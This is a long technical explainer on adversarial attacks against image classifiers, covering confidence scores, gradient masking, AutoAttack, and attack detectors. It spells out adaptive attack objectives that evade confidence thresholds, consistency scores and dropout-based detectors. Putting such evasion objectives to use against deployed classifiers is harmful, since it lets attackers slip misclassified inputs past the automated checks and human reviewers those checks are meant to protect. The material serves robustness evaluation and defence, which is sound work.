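Durgule recorded the loss at every attack step for three small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained one network normally and the other two on an equal mixture of unaltered images and images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 for one of these two networks and 0.2 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. These limits equal about 26 and 51 brightness levels, so the experiment provides little evidence about imperceptible changes.

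He then attacked 3,000 images per network, all classified correctly beforehand, for 20 steps with a budget of 0.1. Loss rose quickly for the ordinary network and much more slowly for the two defended ones, and it levelled off for all three before the attack ended. The ordinary network typically failed at the first update, but the total change by then was not small, because each run started with random noise of up to the full budget of 26 levels and the first step could then move a pixel by another six.

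The defended networks ended with mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Because the loss on one image is $-\log p_y$, the exponential of the negative mean loss is the geometric mean of the true class's probability:

$$e^{-0.388} \approx 0.68, \qquad e^{-0.440} \approx 0.64$$

Because the arithmetic mean can't be lower than the geometric mean, the two networks still gave the correct class an average probability of at least 68% and 64% after 20 steps with a visible budget. Durgule doesn't report confidence in the wrong answers, and it can't be calculated from these averages.

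From the similarity of the two loss curves he concludes that loss does not reliably show how robust a network is. His robust accuracies come from a stronger test, in which each of the 10,000 test images was attacked from three random starts and counted as correct only if it survived all three:

| Network | Unaltered | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | Attacked, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
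| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The conclusion relies on the contrast between accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, which were measured at a budget of 0.2. But the loss curves are for a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar losses and their accuracies differed by only 2.3 percentage points.

Comparing losses at a budget of 0.2 might well have distinguished the networks. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. At 0.2, the first defended network misclassified about 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly, which implies a mean loss of at least 0.63 on those images. Durgule recorded the runs at 0.2 but chose to present only those at 0.1.

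His general point still has some merit. By the same reasoning, a mean loss of 0.388 is compatible with any failure rate from zero to 56%. If he lists the two losses in the same order as the networks, the slightly less robust network even had the lower loss at a budget of 0.1. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps an image survived. Many images survived the whole attack on the network trained at 0.2, while the other defended network's failures were spread over many steps.

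Gradient directions were a poor guide to robustness. On a scale where 1 means two successive gradients point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles, the first measurement averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 withstood the larger budget far better, even though its gradient was less steady.

In the expanded version of their study, published under the same title, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2023) measured a quantity closer to confidence. At each step of an attack on one defended CIFAR-10 network, they recorded the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability of the right class. This difference starts near −1 for a confident correct answer and can rise to 1 for a confident error.

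The researchers plotted the averages for two groups of test images: the 2,423 that all 19 networks in the analysis misclassified under attack, and the 3,298 that none of them did. In the first group, the difference rose rapidly and most images were misclassified after a single step. In the second group, the difference hardly changed. Because the researchers chose the groups by the outcome of the attacks and left out the 4,279 images that fooled only some of the networks, the curves show two extremes rather than the average response of a defended network.

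Some of the images that fooled every network were ambiguous before they were altered, such as a seaplane classified as a ship, or an old car that was labelled a truck but classified as a car. A robust network's confident error on such an image is less surprising than classifying a panda as a gibbon.

### When high confidence hides a weakness

A flat loss curve can mean that a network resists the attack, or that the attack has no usable gradient. The best-known example of the second problem is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. This method trains a network with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$, such as 100, before softmax. It then trains a second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network runs at a temperature of 1 when it is used.

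At $T = 100$, the second network assigns a class 98% probability against a single competing class when that class's logit is about 389 higher. At $T = 1$, the same difference gives the competing class a probability of $e^{-389}$, which is far too small to represent as a 32-bit floating-point number. The computed loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so an attack based on cross-entropy cannot start, even if it uses only the gradient's sign.

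Defensive distillation appeared to reduce the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which compares logits directly, succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time. This attack has no fixed budget, so the result is not a robust accuracy at a stated ε. Distillation's high temperature had made the network harder to attack with one particular loss but had not eliminated adversarial images.

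Croce and Hein showed in 2020 that the scale of the logits alone can produce this effect. They attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps of PGD after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits gave PGD a usable gradient, and the measured robust accuracy was much lower.

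Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the softmax but still grows with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the logit gap to the strongest wrong class, and the denominator makes the ratio independent of scale. The first row of the opening section's table has logits of 4, 2 and 1, with "panda" as the right class, so its DLR is −2/3. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves DLR at −2/3 but reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.17 to zero.

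AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD run with each of these two losses, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the query-based Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if none of the four causes a misclassification. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original robustness evaluations in a large comparison.

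### When low confidence hides a weakness

Schwinn and colleagues found that very low confidence can also make a network look more robust than it is. In the 2021 study, they attacked each network with Auto-PGD using four losses. The fourth is their own loss, Jitter, which rescales the logits to a fixed range, measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the correct one-hot label, and adds random noise so that the attack explores more directions. The table gives the remaining accuracy for six of the 19 networks.

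| Defended network | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large logits | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| High confidence, normal logits | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Logits near zero, first network | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Logits near zero, second network | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Usual confidence, least robust | 45.83% | 45.95% | 47.05% | 44.49% |
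| Usual confidence, most robust | 65.69% | 63.75% | 63.92% | 63.31% |

The first two networks had an average confidence of 94.8%. The two with logits near zero never gave any class a probability above 51%. For the other 15, cross-entropy overestimated accuracy by at most about four percentage points compared with Jitter.

For the first network with logits near zero, rescaling the logits without otherwise changing the cross-entropy attack cut measured accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Replacing cross-entropy with the distance to the correct label made almost no difference, and adding noise lowered accuracy to 7.54%.

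Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss of such a network changes too little between steps for the attack to make progress. The gradient formula in the theory section suggests another possible reason. If all ten classes have a probability of about 10%, the attack pushes the image towards nine wrong classes at once. Rescaling the logits makes it push mainly towards the most probable wrong class.

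The expanded study added networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, bringing the total to 30. Jitter was the most successful loss on all of them, by up to 11.8 percentage points. The researchers designed Jitter after analysing where existing attacks failed on many of these networks, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Jitter is also designed to shrink the perturbation after an image has been misclassified, which makes it useful for measuring accuracy but less useful for finding the highest confidence an attack can reach.

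*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports similar evidence from text classification. Changing a film-review classifier's temperature to make it much more or much less confident made it appear more robust, even though its predicted label for every input stayed the same. The change in confidence had only disrupted the attacks' search for words to alter.

### What a robustness test should report

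A plot of confidence against attack steps should also show the logit gap and its typical value on unaltered images, because a gap of 3 is large for a network whose logits stay near zero but negligible for a distilled network with gaps in the hundreds. The DLR ratio can be used instead to compare networks directly. The plot should also separate the average over all images from the average over misclassified ones, since adversarial training changes both the number of errors and the network's confidence in each.

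Robustness tests need more than one attack loss. In Schwinn and colleagues' full table, cross-entropy was a weaker attack than the Carlini–Wagner loss on 15 of the 19 networks, leaving higher accuracy. On the other four, it was stronger than both Carlini–Wagner and DLR. A tester should run at least one loss of each kind from several random starts, and count an image as robust only if no run causes a misclassification. The relevant confidence is the highest probability that the network assigns to a wrong class in any run, because an average over runs would mix successful attacks with failed ones.

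The attack should run until the loss, the logit gap and the share of misclassified images have all levelled off, and doubling the number of steps should barely change the result. If a curve is flat from the first step, the tester should count the gradient entries that are exactly zero and repeat the attack with rescaled logits. If the loss then begins to rise, the network is less robust than the first attack suggested.

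Even a curve that has properly levelled off applies only to the attack that produced it. MeanSparse, a method for making trained networks more robust, adds an operation that suppresses small variations inside the network. On RobustBench, adding it to the top CIFAR-10 network appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of about two points became a loss of 0.4 points.

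## Tests of confidence as a warning sign

Many systems act on a classifier's answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, and pass the other images to a person. This works only if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, though the scores don't have to match the true chance of being correct.

On unaltered images, wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. In tests without an attacker, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated right from wrong predictions on small photographs, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Confidence also separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of unrelated scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95.

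### The ranking under attack

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran a similar test with attacked images. They attacked 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 test images per run and three runs per network. The attack was PGD with a random start and ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, and it was not designed to evade a detector. The table gives the AUROC of five scores for separating unaltered images from attacked ones.

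| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label agreement across six mild changes | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Label agreement and stable confidence combined | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Distance of inner features from typical values | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of inner features under the mild changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

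An AUROC of 0.37 means that a random unaltered image has higher confidence than a random attacked one only 37% of the time. At 8 levels this falls to 2.3%. When the AUROC is below 0.5, trusting high confidence is worse than guessing, but confidence can still help detect attacks because attacked images usually have the higher confidence. Treating the most confident images as the suspicious ones would raise the AUROC from 0.023 to 0.977.

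High confidence is still not a practical warning sign. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. An unaltered image at 99.99% confidence and an attacked one at 99.9999% count as clearly separated, although most displays would round both to 100%. The reversal also depends on the attack, since an attack that stops when the top two classes tie would produce low confidence instead.

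The same networks' confidence still distinguished unfamiliar images fairly well, separating CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.89. A test on unfamiliar images therefore gives little indication of how confidence will behave under attack.

### What a threshold lets through

The following invented example has 1,000 unaltered images, 50 of which the network misclassifies, and 1,000 attacked images, all misclassified.

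| Images | Total | Accepted at 90% | Accepted at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, right label | 950 | 900 | 760 |
| Unaltered, wrong label | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Attacked, wrong label | 1,000 | 970 | 940 |

The 90% threshold removes 70% of the ordinary errors but only 3% of the attacked images. The error rate on unaltered images drops from 5% overall to 1.6% among those accepted, so the threshold would look effective in a test without an attacker. The example's figures for unaltered images are realistic. In one of Kalita and Singh's analyses of such images, about 600 predictions per run had a confidence of at least 90%, and about 15 of these were wrong.

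Raising the threshold to 99% rejects another 140 correct answers and only 30 more attacked images. A stricter threshold reduces the total number of accepted errors, but a larger share of them come from attacked images. If one image in 100 is attacked, that share is 40% at the 90% threshold and 70% at the 99% threshold.

A confidence threshold stops attacks that end near a tie between classes, but an attacker can easily continue past the tie. With two classes, 90% confidence requires a logit gap of only 2.2. In the theory section's worked example, reaching 90% takes a further change of about 0.4 of a brightness level beyond the tie, and reaching 99% takes about 0.8.

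### Agreement across mild changes

The combined score in the comparison above relies on changes that should not affect the label. Kalita and Singh rotate the image by two degrees, make it 10% brighter, raise its contrast by 10%, add faint noise, blur it slightly or save it as a JPEG. They apply each change separately to the original input and classify the six results. If $S$ is the share of copies that keep the label and $D$ is the average absolute change in confidence, the score is

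$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D).$$

For example, an ordinary image that keeps its label under all six changes, while its confidence moves by 0.02 on average, would score 0.99. An attacked image that keeps its wrong label under three of the changes, while its confidence moves by 0.2 on average, would score 0.65.

The second term can miss a switch between classes, because $D$ compares the highest probability before and after a change even if the two probabilities belong to different classes. If the prediction goes from "cat" at 99% to "dog" at 99%, $D$ shows no difference, but the label term detects the switch.

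Blurring and JPEG compression can remove part of the fine pattern that an attack adds, so the wrong label may disappear. Faint noise is much less useful. With noise alone, the score's AUROC fell from 0.583 at an attack budget of 2 levels to 0.224 at 4 and 0.061 at 8. The noise typically moves each colour value by about two and a half levels, which is too little to reverse a wide logit gap. At the larger budgets, it therefore affected attacked images less than unaltered ones.

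Before running the attacks, Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would detect them better than confidence, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. On unaltered images, however, confidence was better at separating right from wrong predictions, with an average AUROC of 0.920 across the same 14 networks, compared with 0.904 for consistency. Consistency also takes longer to compute because it requires classifying extra copies of each image. In a separate timing test, seven classifications per image took 8 to 15 times as long as one.

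A defender might combine both scores in a small model trained on examples of the problem. Kalita and Singh tried this for ordinary image corruption, such as blur and sensor noise. Consistency helped most where the networks were most overconfident, but only if the training examples included similar corruption. When they trained the model on other kinds of corruption and tested it on noise, adding consistency raised the AUROC by just 0.002. These tests did not involve an attack, but an attacker may also choose a kind of image that is missing from the defender's training examples.

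### An attack on the agreement score

Kalita and Singh also designed an attack to evade the score. It maximises

$$\text{CE}(z(x'),y) - \frac{\lambda}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\Big[\text{CE}\big(z(T_kx'),\hat y(x')\big)+\big|c(T_kx')-c(x')\big|\Big].$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the correct class and $\hat y(x')$ is the network's current label. $T_kx'$ is the image after one of the six changes, and $c$ is confidence. The first term pushes the image away from its correct label. The sum penalises instability, and λ sets its weight. The attack took 20 steps on four of the networks.

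| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At λ = 5, attacked images were more stable than unaltered ones, but few were misclassified. Kalita and Singh conclude that, with this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the image stable, but rarely both. The detection figures appear to include attacks that failed to change the label, so an AUROC of 0.09 doesn't mean successful attacks were that hard to detect. Among attacked images, the score still separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87.

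However, the formula itself may cause much of the trade-off. Before the label flips, $\hat y(x')$ is the correct class. The first term then rewards a higher loss for that class on the image, while the sum rewards a lower loss for it on six slightly changed copies. If the copies have nearly the same gradient as the image, the two effects almost cancel at λ = 1, and at λ = 5 the attack mainly pushes the image towards the correct class.

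An attacker could avoid this conflict by choosing a wrong class in advance and raising its probability on the image and all six copies together. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger objectives and make no claim of robustness. Even their own attack was usable with λ = 1 and a budget of 8 levels, where it changed the label of 86% of images and the detector's AUROC was only 0.67.

### Flagging scores that are too high

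If PGD makes networks unusually confident, a detector could flag extreme scores instead of low ones. Softmax hides most of the difference once it saturates, so Ozbulak and colleagues proposed in their 2019 paper to check the highest logit. For each class they collect the logits of correctly classified training images and set the threshold at

$$T = Q_3 + k(Q_3-Q_1).$$

A quarter of the logits lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter above $Q_3$. The difference between $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ is the interquartile range (IQR), which a few extreme values hardly affect. If the quartiles are 14 and 18 and $k$ is 3, the threshold is 30, and the detector flags any image that gets a higher logit for that class.

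A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms but makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection. These are the percentages of genuine images that the method wrongly flagged.

| Dataset and network | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0 |
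| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0 |

For their main experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ that flagged no image in either the training or the test set. This value was between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network. Because they chose $k$ using the test images, the false-alarm rate of zero does not predict the rate on new images.

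They then report how much "space" the method covers, from 26% for MNIST to between 75% and 89% for the three ImageNet networks. For each class, they subtract the threshold from the highest logit that any of their adversarial images reached, divide the difference by that logit, and then average over the classes. The result is a proportion of the logit scale, although the table's caption describes it as an approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected.

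Suppose the threshold is a logit of 30 and the most extreme of 500 adversarial images reaches 150. The space covered is (150 − 30)/150, or 80%. If the other 499 images stay below 30, the method detects one image in 500. Running the attack on that one image until its logit reaches 300 would raise the space covered to 90% without detecting any more images. Adding 10 to every logit, including those used to set the threshold, would lower the original 80% to 75%, although the method would flag the same images.

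A cap on the highest logit also allows confidence close to 100%. With 1,000 classes, if the highest logit is 20 and the other 999 are zero, the confidence is 99.9998%. A workable cap has to allow logits this high because many genuine images get them.

Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade it by keeping the logit below the threshold. They consider it unfair to the defender to assume that the attacker knows both the network and its defence, and they recommend the check as a first filter that takes little computation. It could remove images from attacks that run far too long, but it gives no protection against an attacker who stops earlier.

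### Detectors that attackers know about

Many detectors have failed for the same reason. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They first ran a strong attack that ignored the detector, and six methods were much less effective than previously believed. They then wrote a new attack loss for each method, so that the image had to fool both the classifier and the detector. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

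One method, by Gong and colleagues, uses a second neural network to label images as natural or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit is

$$(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

$Z_F$ are the original logits, and $Z_D$ is positive if the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the highest original logit is 10, the extra class has a logit of 15 when $Z_D$ is 0.5, which makes it the prediction, but only 5 when $Z_D$ is −0.5. The attack therefore only has to give an ordinary wrong class the highest logit to both cause a misclassification and pass the detector.

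The table shows how much the images had to change, on average, with and without each detector.

| What the detector examines | Dataset | Mean $L_2$ change without it | Mean $L_2$ change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How common the inner features are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
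| Disagreement when units switch off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Gong's detector caught 98% of the attacks made without accounting for it, but none of those designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ change of 0.227 corresponds to about one brightness level per colour value. The last two detectors increased the change needed to fool them much more, but this was on images of digits, where the needed change was already large.

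Some apparent signs of an attack came from the dataset. A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for unusual variation in directions that natural images hardly use. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of natural digits are nearly always black, and typical attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can avoid this detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no such detectable difference on CIFAR-10. The detector based on how common an image's inner features are also failed on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

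### Copying an ordinary image's confidence

By 2020, most papers on defences included some test against an attacker who knew the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The defenders acknowledged that the attacks worked in twelve cases and did not reply in the other.

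One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd* by Roth and colleagues, looks for abnormal logits. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the noise lowers the predicted class's average logit lead over each other class. It rejects the image if the lead drops by more than a threshold. These invented numbers, with a threshold of 2, show what it detects.

| Image | Lead before noise | Average lead after noise | Drop | Rejected |
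|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | 0.1 | −4.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Ordinary PGD | 30.0 | 22.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Attack that copies an ordinary lead | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.4 | No |

The method can detect the PGD image even though noise does not change its label. Kalita and Singh's noise-only score relied on the label and the confidence, but noise hardly changes either when the gap is wide.

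Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ordinary attacks end either too close to the boundary or with too much confidence. They therefore stopped maximising the loss. They picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match it, by minimising

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

If logit matching is exact, the attacked image has the same confidence as a genuine image of the wrong class. The detector's original evaluation reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time and reduced detection to 17%, or 10% for a version with ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the logits match on average under noise, the detector caught none of the attacked images, which is below its false-alarm rate on ordinary images.

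Another of the thirteen defences, by Li and colleagues, rejects images whose full list of class probabilities is unusual for the predicted class. An attack that ignored this check still passed it 80% of the time on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, an attack that copied the inner features of a genuine image succeeded every time. When the inner features match, so does every score the network computes from them, including softmax confidence.

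Logit matching may be harder on an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to an image cannot easily reproduce another class's logits on such a network, but they leave open how well the detector would work with one.

### A detector implies a classifier

Detectors' repeated failures raise the question of whether detection is easier than correct classification, though they don't prove that every detector must fail. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector for changes up to ε yields a similarly robust classifier for changes up to ε/2.

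Suppose a system accepts an original image with its correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of it. An attacker then changes the original by at most ε/2. The construction classifies the altered image by searching all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and using that image's label. The search will succeed because the original is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is correct.

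Nobody can run such a search over all possible images in practice. Tramèr uses the result to judge how plausible a detector's claims are. A claim of 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16 levels, counting rejected attacks as successes for the detector, would imply a classifier with roughly 90% robust accuracy at 8 levels. The top network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at that level. Tramèr checked the claims for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the implied classifier was far more robust than any known one. This is a good reason to expect a stronger attack to succeed, though it doesn't identify the error in each evaluation.

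*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same series of failures and still finds no defence that combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

### Dropout and ensembles

A single confidence score comes from one network with fixed parameters. A Bayesian neural network instead uses many plausible settings of the parameters, and an ensemble combines several trained networks. If the predictions from these settings or networks differ, the input may be unusual. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, approximates the Bayesian approach with little computation.

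Feinman and colleagues used dropout as a detector, one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner re-tested. It classifies an image $L$ times with different units switched off and computes

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert_2^2-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\rVert_2^2,$$

where $F_r(x)$ is the list of probabilities from run $r$. This is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. If all runs agree, it is zero. If half the runs give two classes probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the other half the reverse, it is 0.48. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, on MNIST, a threshold of 0.02. With two classes, that threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

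The dropout detector caught 75% of the ordinary attacks tested on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to evade it. That attack combined the logits and the uncertainty measure, which is computed from softmax probabilities, in one formula, and this gave it poor gradients.

Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random patterns of switched-off units and treated each as a separate network. An attack on the average of these networks' logit-based losses makes nearly every pattern produce the same wrong label, so the uncertainty stays low. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the required $L_2$ change rose about fivefold to 1.1, a typical change of five brightness levels. They judged the change imperceptible by eye.

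Dropout was the only one of the ten methods that they did not consider completely broken. They wrote that evading it required larger changes to the image than evading any other method, although on MNIST its figure of 3.68 is slightly below the 3.81 for the detector based on common inner features. Testing for disagreement therefore forced the attacker to change images more, but low disagreement did not prove that an image was genuine.

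An attacker can treat an ensemble in the same way. Suppose four of five networks give the wrong class 99% confidence and the fifth gives it 5%. The average is about 80%, so a 90% threshold rejects the image. If the attack also targets the fifth network and raises its confidence to 99%, the average becomes 99% and the image passes. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, two of which, Ensemble Diversity and EMPIR, rely on several networks.

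Ensembles may not help much with ordinary errors either. In Kalita and Singh's tests on unaltered images, an ensemble of five final layers on a shared network had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single final layer. Five separately trained networks would differ more from one another, so this is a weak test of ensembles in general.

### Training a network to doubt altered images

A threshold could still work if training made the network less confident the further an attack moved an image. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed this in 2020 as confidence-calibrated adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training asks for the correct label everywhere within the budget. Their method asks for it only near the original, and for growing uncertainty further away. With $K$ classes, the target probability of the correct class is

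$$\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho},$$

and each wrong class gets $(1-\lambda)/K$. The exponent ρ sets how quickly certainty falls. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the correct class is 100% on the original image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and 10.1% at half of it. From the full budget onwards, all ten classes get 10%.

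During training, the attack maximises the highest probability given to any wrong class, because a high enough probability would get the image past the threshold. The network doesn't need to recognise the original class in an attacked image if it rejects the image. Stutz and colleagues hoped that this training would also protect against larger changes and other norms than those it used, and reported that it did in their tests.

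A fair evaluation must count how often an attack produces a wrong label with confidence above the threshold. Testing with an attack that stops when the label flips, or that spreads the probability over several wrong classes, would make the protection look stronger than it is. Tramèr's argument also applies here, since a network that reliably rejects attacks up to ε would yield a classifier robust up to ε/2.

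The training target also makes it easy for an attacker to cause rejections. If the network becomes uncertain whenever someone alters an image slightly, a small change is enough to send a correctly classified image to a person for review.

### Attacks that keep the label

Some attacks aim to distort the confidence score and leave the label as it is. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, describe two such attacks that Obadinma and colleagues developed for images. If $p_k$ is the probability of the predicted class, the underconfidence attack minimises

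$$p_k-\max_{j\neq k}p_j,$$

which brings the top two classes close together. The overconfidence attack minimises $1-p_k$. Both stop before the label changes, so a test that measures only accuracy finds nothing wrong.

Dang and colleagues point out that confidence can fall further even when the top two classes are nearly tied. With ten classes, the underconfidence attack could end with two classes near 50%, while an even spread would put all ten at 10%. They therefore push the probabilities towards an even spread. Their experiments are on graphs, which represent connections such as payments between accounts. Changing one connection in a graph can flip the label by accident, whereas an attack on an image can make much smaller adjustments.

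The harm depends on how people use the score. Dang and colleagues give the example of a fraudster whose fraud score falls from 99% to 60%. The system still labels the account fraudulent, but may no longer act on it automatically. Conversely, falsely high confidence can keep an incorrect decision from reaching a reviewer.

An attacker who knows the correct labels can combine the two attacks. In 2021, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv published a method that lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. They reported that it worked on ImageNet networks and disrupted the uncertainty estimates of ensembles and dropout.

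In the invented example above, the network classified 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. If such an attack lowered the confidence of all 950 to 60% and raised that of the 50 errors to 95%, accuracy would stay at 95%, but the 90% threshold would accept only the 50 wrong answers. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions would be zero.

According to Dang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, more accurate models and datasets with more classes are more vulnerable to calibration attacks. One reason is that an attack can push confidence further below accuracy in both cases. If a network is 90% accurate on ten classes and an attack lowers its confidence to just above 10% without changing its predicted labels, confidence and accuracy differ by almost 80 percentage points. For a network that is 60% accurate, the difference is almost 50 points. With 1,000 classes, confidence can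 fall to about 0.1%, which widens the difference for the 90% accurate network to nearly 90 points. Raising that network's confidence to 100% would create a difference of only 10 points.

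## Other models, printed photographs and commercial services

Most of the attacks described so far were white-box. A black-box attacker can prepare an image on their own network, and the attack transfers if the unknown target network also mislabels the image. The attacker can see how confident their own network is in the wrong label, but this helps only if that confidence indicates how likely the image is to fool another network.

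### A larger logit lead

Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different halves of the MNIST digits and attacked one of them. They varied κ, the margin by which their attack requires the wrong class's logit to exceed all others. As they raised κ from 0, the share of altered images that also fooled the other network rose linearly, reaching nearly 100% at a κ of about 20 and then levelling off.

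Confidence would have been a poor guide to this rise in transfer, because it is already at least 99.96% at κ = 10 and about half of the rise came beyond that point.

The lead an attacker needs also depends on the second network. When Carlini and Wagner tested images altered to fool an ordinary network on a defensively distilled one, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. They did not limit the size of the change to the image in either test, and a larger lead usually requires a larger change. The better transfer may therefore be due as much to the larger change as to the larger lead.

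### Level confidence, rising transfer

Ozbulak and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet in their 2018 paper. They made about 2,000 adversarial images using VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-50 throughout the attack. The share that fooled ResNet-50 kept rising while VGG-16's confidence stayed level, at 100% when they raised the score of one wrong class and near 0.6 when they raised the scores of two. All six pairings of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 showed this pattern.

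Transfer reaches 100% in the plots only because they exclude images that had not transferred by the end. With those images included, the final share was between 80% and 92%. The attack also did not limit the size of the perturbation, so some of the later images may have been visibly altered.

The highest logit predicted transfer better than confidence did, but not reliably. It was much lower when the attack raised the scores of two classes, even though those images also transferred.

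*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on commercial cloud services, seems to contradict both experiments. It found that transfer improved with the gap between softmax probabilities but not with κ, the gap between logits.

The probability gap and the logit gap can differ greatly when there are many classes. A 3-logit lead over one serious rival, with the other classes negligible, gives the top class a probability of 95% and the rival 5%. The same lead over 999 equal rivals gives the top class a probability of only 2%. Once softmax has saturated, however, the probability gap can hardly grow, so it cannot explain further improvement in transfer. The probability gap may therefore matter more before saturation and the logit gap more after it, though this is a conjecture.

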